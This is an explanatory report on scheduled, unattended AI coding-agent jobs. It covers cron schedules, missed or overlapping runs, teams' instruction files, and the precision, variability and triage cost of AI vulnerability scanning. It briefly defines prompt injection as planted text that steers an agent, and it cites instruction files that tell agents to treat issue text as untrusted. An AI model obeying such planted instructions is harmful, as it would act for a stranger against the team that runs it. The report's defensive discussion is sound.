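# Unattended scheduled AI jobs in software: reliability, review and cost

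## What an unattended scheduled job is and how one run works

An unattended scheduled job is a stored instruction that starts a language model at set times without a person present. Software teams use these jobs to search code for security holes, try to fix reported bugs, sort incoming reports and keep documentation consistent with the program. Each execution of a job, from start to finish, is called a run, so a job scheduled for every weeknight produces about 260 runs a year.

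Programmers often call these jobs "cron jobs" after cron, the Unix timer program that has started backups and clean-up scripts since the 1970s. A cron schedule has five fields: minute, hour, day of the month, month and day of the week. An asterisk means "every", so `0 2 * * *` runs a job at 2 a.m. every day, and `0 9,17 * * MON-FRI` runs one at 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. from Monday to Friday. Some schedules are easy to misread. According to Microsoft's *Create and manage agent automations*, `0 9 1 * MON` runs a job on the first of every month and on every Monday, not only when the first is a Monday.

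A traditional cron job runs a script that repeats the same commands each time. The newer kind of scheduled job starts an agent, which is a language model that works in a loop: it calls tools and reads the results before choosing its next step. These tools might include a shell, which executes typed commands, or an issue tracker, which is a database of bug reports and requests. Vendors measure and bill this work in tokens, units of text about as long as a short word or part of one.

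The agent works on a repository, which holds a project's code and its history. It normally submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that people can review before somebody merges it into the main code. Many projects also use continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds the software and runs its tests on each proposed change. Many scheduled jobs take their tasks from the backlog, the list of reported bugs and requested work that nobody has done yet.

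A security scan reports findings, which are suspected vulnerabilities. A finding that is not a real vulnerability is a false positive, and the share of findings that are real is the scan's precision. Triage means deciding which findings or issues are real, how serious they are and who should handle them. Silent failures and prompt injection are hazards of unattended work. In a silent failure, the error signal never reaches a person in a form they can act on. Prompt injection is text that a stranger puts where an agent will read it, so that the agent will follow the stranger's instructions.

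### One run at two in the morning

Anthropic launched scheduled jobs for its coding agent, Claude Code, on 14 April 2026. The first example in Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (2026) is a job that runs at 2 a.m. every night with the instruction "pull the top bug from Linear, attempt a fix, and open a draft PR". Linear is an issue tracker, and a draft PR is a pull request marked as not yet ready to merge. Developers had run such jobs before, but they had to manage the timer, the machine and the connections to other services themselves. Anthropic has since renamed the feature from "routines" to "scheduled tasks".

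The owner sets up the job once by saving a prompt (the written instruction), the repositories to work on, and connectors, which are links to outside services such as Linear. When the timer fires, Anthropic opens a new session on a machine in its cloud, with no conversation left over from the night before. The machine clones each repository (downloads a working copy) and starts from the default branch, the main line of the code. A setup script installs the software the project needs.

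The session then receives the saved prompt and the loop begins. In a typical run, the agent would query Linear through the connector and read the bug at the top of the list. It would search the code for a likely cause, edit a file, run the tests in the shell, read the error messages and edit again. Every round uses tokens because the model must read the results of its commands.

The agent puts its changes on a branch, a separate line of the code's history, whose name begins with `claude/` unless the prompt specifies another name. It pushes the branch to GitHub, which hosts the repository, and opens the draft pull request from there. The pull request carries the owner's name because the job acts through the owner's GitHub account. The run leaves a full transcript of the session and a row in the job's history, marked "Error" if the run failed and unmarked if it succeeded. Anthropic warns that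 this outcome describes how the session ended, and that an owner has to open the transcript to find out whether the agent did the work.

GitHub offers nearly the same job for its own agent, Copilot. In one example from GitHub's *About Copilot automations*, the agent checks for failing tests on the main branch each night, attempts a fix and opens a draft pull request. Automatic workflows do not run on that pull request until a person with write access approves them. A project that relies on those workflows for CI will therefore have no CI results for the change until then, even if the agent ran its own tests overnight.

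Vendors call whatever starts a run a trigger, and a timer is only one kind. Anthropic's jobs can also start when a monitoring tool sends a web request or when an event occurs in the repository. GitHub's *Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) lists hourly, daily and weekly intervals, as well as new issues and new or updated pull requests. The *Automations* manual from Cursor, another maker of coding agents, also lists messages in the chat service Slack and incidents in the alerting service PagerDuty. One job may have several triggers. In every case, someone wrote the prompt beforehand and may not be present when the run begins.

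### With nobody there to ask

When a developer types "fix the top bug" into a chat window, the agent can ask what they mean if the request is unclear. During a scheduled run at two in the morning, nobody is there to answer, so the agent has to choose an interpretation. "Top" could mean the most urgent bug, the oldest, or the first in the list. An instruction to "attempt a fix" doesn't specify how long to try or what to do after failing. A draft pull request opened on Monday does not close the bug, so if nobody has reviewed the draft by Tuesday, the same bug may still be at the top and a new session may open a second draft for it.

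Anthropic tells owners of scheduled jobs to make the prompt self-contained and explicit about what to do and what success looks like. A chat user can correct a vague instruction after one poor answer, but a scheduled agent follows it on every run until somebody rewrites it. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about outdated assumptions, which can cause unsuitable changes and extra review work in run after run.

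The vendors' advice on writing prompts is mostly to answer the agent's questions in advance. Cursor recommends decision rules for different cases and a quality bar for when the agent should open a pull request, leave a comment or do nothing. OpenAI, whose coding agent is Codex, suggests in *Automations* that owners try the prompt by hand before scheduling it and then read the first few results. A fuller version of the two o'clock prompt might be: take the highest-priority open bug that has no open pull request; write a test that reproduces it; if you can't reproduce it within thirty minutes, leave a comment listing the attempts and stop; change nothing outside the payments folder; open one draft pull request. This is several times as long as Anthropic's example and still doesn't cover what to do if Linear is down.

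Some questions concern permission rather than meaning, and here the products behave differently when nobody replies:

- Codex jobs ask for no approval at all where the organisation allows that setting. An action beyond the limits of the sandbox, the restricted environment in which the agent works, simply fails.
- In Anthropic's cloud a second model usually allows or blocks actions that would otherwise wait for the owner. After repeated blocks the run stops and waits until someone answers.
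- Jobs in Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, start out with manual permissions, according to Carrow (2026), in *VS Code Agents Can Now Work While You're Away*, so the session waits whenever the agent needs approval.
- The general-purpose tasks in OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* may also pause at an action that requires approval.

If a scheduled run starts at two o'clock, stops five minutes later to ask for permission and gets no answer until nine, it has done only five minutes' work in seven hours. For jobs on the owner's own computer, Anthropic recommends starting the first run by hand, watching for permission questions and choosing "always allow" for each one, so that later runs skip most of them. Anthropic's cloud service treats the stored prompt as an assignment, not as consent to particular actions during the run.

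An agent that starts in a fresh session has no memory of earlier runs. Cursor lets its agents keep notes between runs of the same job, and turns this on by default. OpenAI's standalone Codex jobs start afresh each time, but it also offers a type that returns to one continuing conversation, which suits checking on a long-running command or a pull request under review. Without notes or a continuing conversation, the agent has to work out what earlier runs did from what they left behind, such as open pull requests and comments in the issue tracker.

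### A laptop, a vendor's cloud or a CI service

The timer and the agent can run in three places. On a developer's own machine, the job can use local tools and files that exist nowhere else, including unfinished changes. In a vendor's cloud, the company that sells the agent supplies the machine. On a continuous integration (CI) service, the job runs on the same system that builds and tests the project's code. GitHub Actions is the most relevant CI service here because GitHub has built a product for scheduled agents, GitHub Agentic Workflows, on top of it. A team writes its instructions in a text file, and a compiler turns the file into a GitHub Actions workflow.

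Most of the large vendors now offer more than one place to run a scheduled job. Anthropic offers both local and cloud jobs. Microsoft's editor and GitHub's Copilot app can each run a job on the user's computer or in GitHub's cloud. Cursor runs its scheduled agents in the cloud. As of May 2026, OpenAI's instructions for Codex required the app to be running and the project to be on the computer's disk. On 30 September, VeitB (2026) announced in *Meet the all new Codex Cloud*, on OpenAI's developer forum, that Codex agents could keep working with the laptop closed, though the example was a task that a person starts and then steers from a phone.

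A job scheduled on a laptop doesn't run if the laptop is asleep at the scheduled time. When the laptop wakes, Anthropic's desktop app checks the last seven days and starts only one catch-up run, for the most recent time it missed. A daily job that missed six nights runs once. If the prompt tells the agent to review only the last 24 hours of changes, about five days of changes go unread. Telling it to review all changes since the last run would avoid this, as long as the agent has a record of when that run happened. The catch-up run may also start at an odd hour. Anthropic gives the example of a nine o'clock job that starts at eleven at night, and suggests a prompt that tells the agent to skip the review after five in the afternoon and post a summary of what was missed instead.

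Microsoft says only that a catch-up run may follow an interruption, and owners should not rely on one for every missed run. Carrow also includes a July 2026 bug report in which VS Code skipped a run because the application had started before its models were ready.

Cloud jobs do not depend on the laptop, but they can still miss runs. If the connection to GitHub has expired, Anthropic skips the job's runs, and after 72 hours without a connection it turns the job off. According to Anthropic's *Scheduled deployments*, the company's service for businesses that build their own agents does not make up runs missed while a job's owner had paused it. When a rate limit blocks a start, that service records the failure and waits for the next scheduled time. 9to5Mac reported that OpenAI may pause scheduled tasks in ChatGPT after a period of inactivity.

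When demand for GitHub Actions, a CI service, is high, some queued jobs may never run, according to GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows*. GitHub also disables scheduled workflows in a public repository after 60 days without activity. This saves computing time on abandoned projects, but it can also stop the nightly security scan of an inactive library that thousands of other programs still use.

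Scheduled jobs can start late, partly because many are set for the same round times. GitHub's *Fuzzy Schedule Time Syntax Specification* attributes peaks in load to developers who pick midnight or the full hour. For its agentic workflows, GitHub lets developers write a loose time such as "daily" and spreads out the actual start times. Anthropic advises cloud users to pick 9:07 over 9:00. Its service for custom agents adds a delay of up to 15 per cent of the interval between runs, capped at nine minutes, so a job that runs hourly or less often can start up to nine minutes late. Cursor says only that a job may start late but never early.

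Scheduled jobs can also delay other people's work. On 20 January 2026, a change in the pattern of scheduled jobs overloaded a shared part of GitHub Actions for a little over an hour. According to GitHub's *Run start delays in Actions* (2026), the overload affected about 23 per cent of workflow runs at its peak, with an average delay of 11 minutes. The delayed jobs included some that people had started by hand, and all of them eventually finished.

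Starting eleven minutes late hardly matters for a nightly bug fix, but it can leave a gap when the prompt defines a window of time. If a job summarises "the last 24 hours" at 2:00 on Monday and at 2:11 on Tuesday, neither summary covers 2:00 to 2:11 on Monday.

Time zones can shift a job by whole hours. GitHub Actions ran every schedule in UTC, the world's reference time, until GitHub (2026) added a time zone setting in March. The cloud jobs that users create from Microsoft's editor still use UTC, so their local start time shifts when the clocks change. Scheduling in local time can also cause problems. In most of the United States, the clocks jump from 2 a.m. to 3 a.m. on one night each March, so a job scheduled for 2 a.m. local time has no matching time that night.

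**Overlapping runs.** If an hourly job takes 90 minutes, the next run comes due before the first has finished. Anthropic's local jobs skip the new run if the old one is still going, and Microsoft's local jobs allow only one session at a time. This prevents two agents from working on the same bug, but it works only if the scheduler correctly detects when a run has ended. In spring 2026 a Cursor user, varunt, reported in *Cursor automations stopped running on hourly schedule* that an hourly job had stopped after 20 March, while daily jobs and manual starts still worked. Cursor's support staff found that one run had become stuck and left a record marking it as active, so the system skipped every later run even though the timer kept firing. Their fix was to delete the job and recreate it.

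GitHub Actions does the opposite by default. Several runs of one workflow may proceed at the same time, according to GitHub's *Concurrency*, so two sessions of the agent with the two o'clock prompt could each open a pull request for the same bug. A project can restrict a workflow to one run at a time. One more run may then wait, and if a third arrives, it replaces the waiting one. Since May, GitHub (2026) has also offered a queue of up to 100 waiting runs. The queue suits deployments, where each step has to happen in order, but it works badly for a slow agent. If runs start hourly and take 90 minutes, three arrive for every two that finish. The queue then grows by one every three hours and fills in about twelve and a half days, with each run starting later than the one before. A job that only needs the current state of the code loses little if a new run replaces the waiting one.

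Agentic workflows come with stricter settings than ordinary GitHub Actions workflows. According to GitHub's *Concurrency Control*, scheduled runs of the same workflow share one group, and a new run does not cancel the one in progress. Only one agent job can run at a time for each brand of agent across all workflows, so a long documentation job can delay a security scan.

### What teams write in their instruction files

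The fourteen-word prompt is an advertisement, but Khelifi and colleagues examined the instructions that teams write for their own use. They searched public code on GitHub for workflow files that the Agentic Workflows compiler had generated, kept repositories with at least ten stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough sign of interest), and traced the generated files back to their sources. Removing empty and non-English files left 1,248 instruction files from 276 repositories, with a history from July 2025 to August 2026.

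Settings at the top of each file control when the workflow runs, which tools the agent has and what it may change. The instruction follows in ordinary language. The median instruction is 556.5 words long, about forty times the length of Anthropic's example, and the longest exceeds 10,000 words. The median file rates as "difficult" on a standard readability scale, though code and tables lower the score.

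Two of the researchers labelled a random sample of 294 files by hand to see what these words are for. They set aside six as impossible to label, which left 288.

| Content of the instruction | Share of 288 files |
|---|---|
| Required order of steps | 88.2% |
| What to do under different conditions | 87.2% |
| Limits on files, actions or targets | 76.7% |
| Limits on time, retries, tokens or other resources | 38.2% |
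| Memory between runs | 18.1% |
| Defence against prompt injection | 9.4% |

Most teams answer in advance many of the questions an agent would otherwise have to guess at. Far fewer write down the rules that matter most when a job runs unattended and repeatedly. Such rules can be quite concrete. In one weekly news job, the agent must plan its publishing call by minute 42 of a 45-minute limit. The instructions for a clean-up job point the agent to a folder of notes from previous clean-ups. In one of Microsoft's Azure repositories, the agent must treat the text of issues and comments as untrusted.

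Jobs may be better protected than the low figures suggest, because Khelifi and colleagues labelled only the written instructions and left out the settings, where a team can also impose limits. GitHub applies a default spending cap to each run, gives agents read-only access unless the team grants more, and scans proposed outputs for threats. A job can also work without its own memory if it checks existing issues and pull requests before acting. The researchers did not test whether any type of instruction makes runs safer, cheaper or less repetitive. Their two annotators agreed on 83.6 per cent of labelling decisions before settling their differences, so the percentages should be read as approximate. The sample also includes workflows that start on repository events, and it leaves out jobs kept in a vendor's account, such as GitHub's Copilot automations, which are stored outside the repository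 and whose history neither researchers nor the user's colleagues can read.

In one repository of Microsoft's .NET project, the agent's instructions include a limit of one comment, and a setting also caps the number at one. The model may fail to follow the instruction, but the software still enforces the cap. Khelifi and colleagues recommend settings for firm limits and written instructions for matters of judgement. Much of teams' maintenance seems to involve the settings. In the median project, 74.5 per cent of later changes touched the settings and 50 per cent touched the instructions, with some changes touching both.

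Another .NET repository shows how instructions improve with use. Every twelve hours, one job investigates CI failures and files issues. A second job reads the issues and attempts repairs. Each day, a third job reviews the results and the maintainers' comments, then proposes edits to the other jobs' instructions. After maintainers rejected an attempt to alter a cryptography test, the third job proposed a rule that sends such cases to the specialists in charge. The rule took effect only after people reviewed and merged it. Among files whose recorded changes span at least 120 days, 78.2 per cent still received edits in the fourth month. This sample favours well-maintained files, because it excludes any that their owners wrote once and never changed.

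Some teams use instructions written by others. Of the 365 projects in the initial collection, 108 took at least one workflow from a file in someone else's repository. If that file changes, a project's agents may behave differently once the team regenerates the workflow. Khelifi and colleagues advise teams to review the change first, as they would an update to any other outside software.

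## Scanning code for vulnerabilities on a schedule

Security scans suit a schedule because code changes every day and the results can usually wait until morning. Conventional scanners have run on schedules for years. They use static analysis, searching source code for known dangerous patterns without running the program, and produce the same findings each time they scan the same code. A language model can also find mistakes that follow no fixed pattern, such as a missing permission check. But its findings vary between runs and many are wrong, so most of the engineering goes into removing bad findings before anyone reads them.

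GitHub Security Lab, a research team that looks for flaws in open-source software, has published such a system and its results. *How to scan for vulnerabilities* describes the system, the Taskflow Agent, which splits an audit into small tasks and passes the results of each task to the next. Models given one long prompt tended to leave out steps. A person starts the audit with a single command, which a timer could also run. Auditing a medium-sized repository takes an hour or two.

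### From source files to a report

A scan can start from a plain list of files. *Building a Nightly AI Code Scanner with vLLM, ROCm, and JIRA Integration* describes a job that a programmer built to scan the code of a ballistics calculator. The job starts at 11 p.m. and sends up to 50 files to a model running on the programmer's own hardware. Long files caused timeouts, so it sends only the first 300 lines of each.

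GitHub starts with what the code is for. The model divides the repository into components, such as a web server and a command-line tool, and lists each component's entry points (the places where outside data comes in) and what an ordinary user is allowed to do. These notes form a threat model, a description of who might attack the component and what they could gain. Without one, a scanner reports a lot of harmless behaviour. For example, it might report that a user can make a tool run a command, which gives the user no new power if the tool exists to run that user's scripts.

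The model then suggests types of vulnerability each component might have. These are only hypotheses, and GitHub had to tell the model not to start investigating them at this stage. SonicWall, a firewall maker, generates its hypotheses file by file. Madugula's *Finding Vulnerabilities at Scale* describes a model that reads C source files one at a time, in cheap batches that can run overnight. It produces thousands of suspected flaws, and later stages discard most of them.

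A suspected flaw matters only if an attacker can reach it. GitHub checks this in a fresh session, with a prompt that labels the suspected flaws as unverified and allows the model to conclude that nothing is wrong. To report a vulnerability, the model must give the file and line number, a realistic attack and what the attacker would gain.

Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners* describes a false alarm that a careful reachability check should have removed. A model rated a database query as critical because the code built the query by inserting a name into text. If attackers control the inserted text, they can add their own commands, which is called SQL injection. Here the name was a constant in the program, so no outsider could change it.

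Asking more models doesn't always catch this kind of mistake. Madugula gives a constructed example of a function that rewrites special characters for a web page. The rewriting can make text seven times longer, and the function doesn't check that the result fits in the memory set aside for it. Three models from different companies all judged the function dangerous. An agent with access to the whole codebase then traced the 11 places that call it and found that each sets aside nine times the original length. The function is safe with those calls, but a new call that sets aside too little memory would make it unsafe.

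A working attack is the best evidence that a finding is real. GitHub reported that its audit had found a version of the chat program Rocket.Chat that accepted any password. The password comparison returned a promise, JavaScript's placeholder for a result that isn't ready yet. The code didn't wait for the result, and JavaScript treats a promise as "true", so every password passed. GitHub's researchers confirmed this by setting up the affected version and writing a small program that logged in with an arbitrary password.

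They did that work by hand. In earlier work, GitHub researchers used the same framework to triage alerts from CodeQL, the company's static-analysis tool, and found about 30 real vulnerabilities even though the model could only fetch and search files. A scheduled job with a sandbox could also try to trigger the flaw. *LLM Security Automation Isn’t a Drop-In Scanner Yet* suggests asking for a minimal proof, such as a failing test, with every finding and marking findings without one as unverified.

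Repeated runs often report the same flaw in different words, so the pipeline has to merge duplicates. It should also compare new findings with those people have already dismissed. In the CodeQL work, the model could read the reasons people gave for closing earlier alerts. It dropped one new alert because an earlier reason described a custom permission check that also applied there.

The last step is to file a report. GitHub's triage workflow rejects reports with missing or contradictory details. For each remaining report, it opens an issue that includes the relevant code. The ballistics job opens a ticket only if the model rates its confidence at 75 per cent or more. If a run produces more than five findings, the job writes one summary ticket to avoid flooding the tracker. Anyone can read the issues in a public repository, so a job that may find serious flaws needs a private place to report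 them.

### Forty repositories and 19 reports

GitHub published counts from 40 repositories, mostly web applications with many users. It had scanned each of them about twice on average.

| Stage | Findings left |
|---|---|
| Suggested by the model | 1,003 |
| Marked as vulnerabilities by the audit | 139 |
| After removal of duplicates | 91 |
| After removal of false positives, by hand | 71 |
| Serious enough to report | 19 |

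The 52 findings that separate the last two rows were real but minor, such as flaws that only a malicious administrator could use during installation. The precision of the 91 findings is therefore 78 per cent if every real flaw counts and 21 per cent if only the reported ones do, and the lower figure matters more to a team that has to read the list every morning.

All 20 false positives pointed to real code, but the model had missed something that blocked the attack, such as a protection in the browser or a second login check. GitHub later added a filter for minor flaws, which removed about half of them. It also downgraded a couple of borderline vulnerabilities that the researchers had reported, so they prefer a longer list.

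GitHub does not report how many of the 864 suggestions that the audit rejected were real flaws. The figures therefore show how many reported findings were real, but not how many vulnerabilities the scan missed.

The audit did best on logic errors. It confirmed 6 of 24 suggestions about business rules and 38 of 241 about access control. For example, it found that any signed-in customer of a shop running the online store software WooCommerce could see the names, addresses and phone numbers of people who had ordered as guests. Static analysis has trouble with such flaws because it has no information about what a customer should be allowed to see.

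Only three suggestions concerned memory safety, the class of errors in which a program reads or writes the wrong part of memory, and the audit confirmed none of them. Most of the 40 projects use languages that prevent these errors, and GitHub also suspects that its method is weak at finding them. The results may therefore not hold for a C library.

### Ten flaws in 10,000 functions

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when vulnerabilities are rare. Suppose 10 of a program's 10,000 functions are vulnerable, and a scan flags 80 per cent of the vulnerable functions and 1 per cent of the safe ones. It flags 8 vulnerable functions and about 100 safe ones, so its precision, the share of findings that are real, is about 7 per cent.

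If *p* is the share of functions that are vulnerable, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, then:

precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Detecting more flaws would barely raise precision, which would still be only 9 per cent if the scan found all ten. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would raise precision to 44 per cent, which is why most of the effort in pipelines like SonicWall's goes into checking.

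A checking stage that keeps 90 per cent of the real findings and drops 95 per cent of the false ones would leave, on average, 7.2 real findings and 5 false ones, raising precision to about 59 per cent. At half an hour per finding, triage time would fall from 54 hours to about 6. The checker would also discard 0.8 real findings on average.

| | Real findings | False findings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
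| Scan alone | 8.0 | 99.9 | 7% |
| Scan and check | 7.2 | 5.0 | 59% |
| Scan and check, after the team fixes the 7.2 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 29% |

The last row uses the same detection rate for the remaining flaws, but they may be harder to find in practice, which would lower the precision further. A scheduled scan's precision tends to fall as the flaws it finds are fixed, because fewer real flaws remain while the false positives continue.

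A second checker with the same accuracy would raise precision from 59 to 96 per cent, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first checker's. In a similar test, Contrast Security had three models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, vote on 523 findings from an earlier scan. The models confirmed 14.9 per cent, but security engineers found that about half of those were false positives. Models that see the same code and lack the same information about the running program can make the same mistake.

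### The same code on different nights

A model chooses each piece of its output partly at random. A small difference early in a run can change which file the agent opens next, and so what information it has when it judges later files. If the agent reads more than fits in the model's working context, the software around it must cut some of the text. *LLM Security Automation Isn't a Drop-In Scanner Yet* points out that lowering the model's randomness setting leaves these other sources of variation, and that many coding agents don't expose the setting at all. Vendors also update their models, so a scan's results may change even if the team changes nothing.

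GitHub warns that a second run sometimes gives entirely different results, and it recommends running the audit several times, perhaps with different models. If each run has a 30 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that seven independent runs all miss it is 0.7 to the seventh power, or about 8 per cent. A week of nightly scans would therefore have about a 92 per cent chance of finding it at least once.

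Repeated scanning works only if every run has a real chance of finding the flaw. The ballistics job never sends line 301 of a file to the model, so it will miss a flaw there every night. An average detection rate can hide this problem. If half the flaws have a 60 per cent chance of being found in each run and the other half have none, the average is still 30 per cent, but a week of nightly scans will find only about half of the flaws.

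False positives also accumulate. If five new ones pass the check each night, the team has 35 to dismiss by the end of the week. If the same five return each night, a job that records dismissals reports them once, while a job that doesn't reports them seven times. Real scans produce a mix of new and repeated false positives.

A scheduled scan can report a steady number of findings while the findings themselves change. Contrast Security ran scanners three times on the same 50,000 lines of Java. With a simple prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned 45, 47 and 47 findings. After Contrast reduced these to about 35 distinct findings, only 6 (17 per cent) appeared in all three runs, and nearly half appeared in just one. A more expensive Opus model returned 32, 36 and 28 findings, and 25 per cent of its distinct findings appeared in every run.

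These figures also allow a rough estimate of how much repeat review a job could save by storing earlier decisions. If about 17 of the 35 findings appeared once, 12 appeared twice and 6 appeared three times, an average run contained about 20 distinct findings, and about 6 of those appeared in no other run. By the third night, a job that stored earlier decisions could have hidden about 14 of the 20 findings. The team would still have had about six new ones to read, even though nobody had changed the code.

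A team can measure its own scanner the same way. *LLM Security Automation Isn't a Drop-In Scanner Yet* recommends picking three fixed versions of the code, scanning each five times and comparing the findings by type, file and line. One measure is the number of findings that two runs share, divided by the number that appear in either run. If one run reports A, B and C and the next reports B, C and D, they share two of four findings, which gives 0.5.

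Dismissals also need an expiry condition. SonicWall's text-rewriting function was safe because of how its 11 callers behaved. If the job records only "not a vulnerability", it may not report the problem when someone adds an unsafe caller. Storing the reason for the dismissal, and rechecking it when related code changes, avoids this.

### What people have found with AI, and what timers have found

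AI-assisted scanning had its most prominent success of 2026 in PHP, the programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites. On 21 October, the PHP project released emergency fixes for two critical vulnerabilities. *PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026) traces both to the way PHP handles fatal errors. A request that runs out of memory and ends abruptly can leave behind corrupted data, which a later request may use. Attackers could read passwords from the server's memory or run their own code on the server without logging in. Every PHP version of the past decade had at least one of the flaws.

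Krazit (2026) reports in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that researchers at the security company Calif found a flaw in August through an OpenAI programme for open-source projects. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* names the model as GPT-5.6 Sol and credits the security company Wiz, where Tzadik and colleagues work, with finding both vulnerabilities independently. Krazit, however, describes Wiz as one of the organisations that later verified the discovery.

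The models seem to have helped most when researchers tried to reproduce a flaw. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reports that the researchers started from a two-year-old bug that had stumped human developers, and that they had working exploits in two weeks. Tzadik and colleagues had to chain several flaws together and adapt the attack to each target's memory layout, which AI models let them do for several applications within hours. A scan that only reads code might have flagged the same error handling but ranked it as minor.

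Specialists directed this work and had help that a nightly job does not have. OpenAI describes two months of coordination among PHP's maintainers, security researchers and companies that prepared protections before the announcement. Krazit reports that the plan to keep the flaws secret until the fixes were ready still broke down at the end, and that many sites went offline as a precaution. The case is good evidence that current models can help experts find and prove serious flaws in old code, but it provides little evidence of how often an unattended scan would do so.

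Other audits gave more modest results. In May 2026, the team behind curl, a data-transfer tool installed on billions of devices, received the results of a scan of its 178,000 lines of code. The scan used Mythos, an Anthropic model then available only to selected organisations, and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, the team concluded that one was a low-severity vulnerability, three were false positives and one was an ordinary bug. Earlier scans with other AI tools, including OpenAI's Codex Security, had led to 200 to 300 fixes in eight to ten months, though only about a dozen of the findings became published vulnerabilities.

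Much less evidence comes from jobs that run on a timer. The ballistics job's author estimates that about 90 per cent of its findings are valid after tuning, but the figure is one person's judgement and counts suggestions such as removing unused code. One of the post's main examples is also doubtful. It describes a crash from division by zero when a bullet fired at a high angle reaches the top of its path. The bullet normally still moves sideways at that point, so only its vertical speed is zero, not its total speed. The code is also written in Rust, where dividing a decimal number by zero gives infinity or an undefined value instead of crashing the program. The author accepted an explanation that was mostly wrong, although a check for zero may still be sensible.

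SonicWall has used its pipeline since mid-2025, and developers take its tickets as part of their normal work. Madugula argues that they would have stopped if the tickets were mostly noise. This is reasonable evidence that the tickets are useful, but SonicWall has not published how many turned out to be real. A significant fraction of findings had not yet gone through the most expensive stage, which traces callers through the whole codebase.

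### What the findings cost to read

In Contrast Security's main test, the scan cost far less than the estimated cost of triaging its findings. A simple scan of 1.8 million lines took seven hours, cost $315 and returned 3,560 findings. Contrast assumes each finding takes a security engineer half an hour to triage, at $72 an hour. That comes to about $128,000, or most of a working year for one engineer, excluding the cost of any fixes.

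Contrast sells a competing product, which monitors applications while they run, and the $128,000 estimate depends on choices that favour its argument. The scan used a basic prompt with no serious checking stage, and the estimate assumes that an engineer reads every finding. Reading only the 1,000 findings that the model rated high-severity would cost $36,000 on the same assumptions, which is still more than 100 times the price of the scan.

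A second test, on a 50,000-line application, compared the simple prompt with two more careful scanners. The table adds Contrast's triage rate of $36 per finding to the price of each scan.

| Scanner | Findings | Scan price | Triage at $36 each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36 | $3 | $1,296 | $1,299 |
| Specialised agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | $50 | $288 | $338 |
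| Claude Security, Claude Opus 4.7 | 19 | $236 | $684 | $920 |

The cheapest scan to run had the highest total cost once triage was included. It also missed the two clearest vulnerabilities in the test, both access-control flaws. The specialised agents and Claude Security (Anthropic's commercial scanner) each found the two flaws. For an application of this size, the results support paying more for a scan that returns fewer but better findings.

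Contrast is more pessimistic because it expects prices to rise steeply on large codebases. Based on a partial run, it estimates that the specialised agents would cost between $43,000 and $107,000 on the 1.8 million lines. Scaling up the $50 scan in proportion to the code gives only $1,800. Larger programs may well cost more per line, since the simple scan cost about three times what proportional scaling predicts, but nobody completed the run needed to test this.

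Contrast also reports that only 3 of 59 distinct findings, or 5 per cent, came from all three scanners. These counts don't match the table, which shows 63 findings in total. If three of the 59 had each been reported three times, the total would be at least 65. Agreement was clearly low, but the exact percentage is unreliable.

Open-source maintainers receive findings from other people's scans as well as their own. During 2025 and early 2026, curl received a flood of AI-written reports about invented functions and harmless code. Stenberg, who created curl, says in *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop* that fewer than one report in twenty was useful. On 1 February 2026, he ended curl's bug bounty, which paid people for reporting vulnerabilities.

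In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), posted in April, Stenberg wrote that junk reports had not been a problem since March. Almost every report now involved AI, 15 to 16 per cent described confirmed vulnerabilities, and many others identified ordinary bugs. But reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. By late May, curl was receiving more than one a day, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes.

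At one report a day, 15 per cent means about one real vulnerability a week, along with six reports that someone must read and reject or treat as ordinary bugs. Before, with half as many reports and at most one in twenty useful, curl would have received one real vulnerability roughly every six weeks. The better reports made curl safer but also created more work, because a real vulnerability needs a fix, a release and a public explanation, while a maintainer can dismiss a report about an invented function fairly quickly. Stenberg said the team was under more pressure than it had ever been.

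More than twenty other open-source projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, reported the same trend when Stenberg asked them. A team that runs a scheduled scanner on software it doesn't maintain should reproduce and deduplicate the findings before reporting them, because the maintainers will otherwise have to do that work for every team that runs a similar scan.

### Every file or only the changes

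Scanning the whole codebase every night means paying to read the same code repeatedly. At Contrast's price of $315 per scan, scanning 1.8 million lines nightly would cost about $115,000 a year, compared with $16,000 for weekly scans. If developers changed 5,000 lines a day, scanning only those lines would cost about 90 cents a day at the same rate. The agent also has to read related code, so the actual cost would be higher, but still far below that of a full scan.

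Scanning only the changes also reduces triage, though perhaps not enough. The simple scan returned about two findings per 1,000 lines, so 5,000 changed lines a day would produce about ten findings. At half an hour each, these would take five hours a day to review, so a scan of changes still needs a good checking stage.

Scanning only changes has three weaknesses:

- It never examines old code. The PHP flaws had been there for more than a decade, so a scan of each day's changes would have passed over them every night.
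- A change in one place can make old code elsewhere dangerous. If a developer added a call to SonicWall's text-rewriting function with too little memory, the new lines might look harmless. The agent would have to follow the call and compare it with the other 11 to see the problem.
- Each change gets only one scan. A flaw that a run finds 30 per cent of the time will usually slip through, whereas three independent runs on the same changes would find it with a probability of 66 per cent.

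Runs can start late or not at all, so each scan of changes should begin from the last version of the code that the job finished scanning, not from a fixed number of hours ago.

For most teams, it makes sense to scan changes every night, more than once if the budget allows, and the whole codebase at longer intervals. A full scan is most useful before the first nightly run, after a large redesign and when a much better model is released. *LLM Security Automation Isn't a Drop-In Scanner Yet* recommends using model-based scans mainly for risky work, such as new login code or unfamiliar outside libraries, and leaving the routine checks on every change to conventional tools.

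As teams clear their old flaws, full scans may find less each time, and new code may account for more of the vulnerabilities that remain. A developer of HAProxy, a program that distributes network traffic among servers, commented under *High-Quality Chaos* that the project was working through a long backlog of bugs, some more than ten years old, and expected fewer reports afterwards.

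## Working through a task backlog automatically

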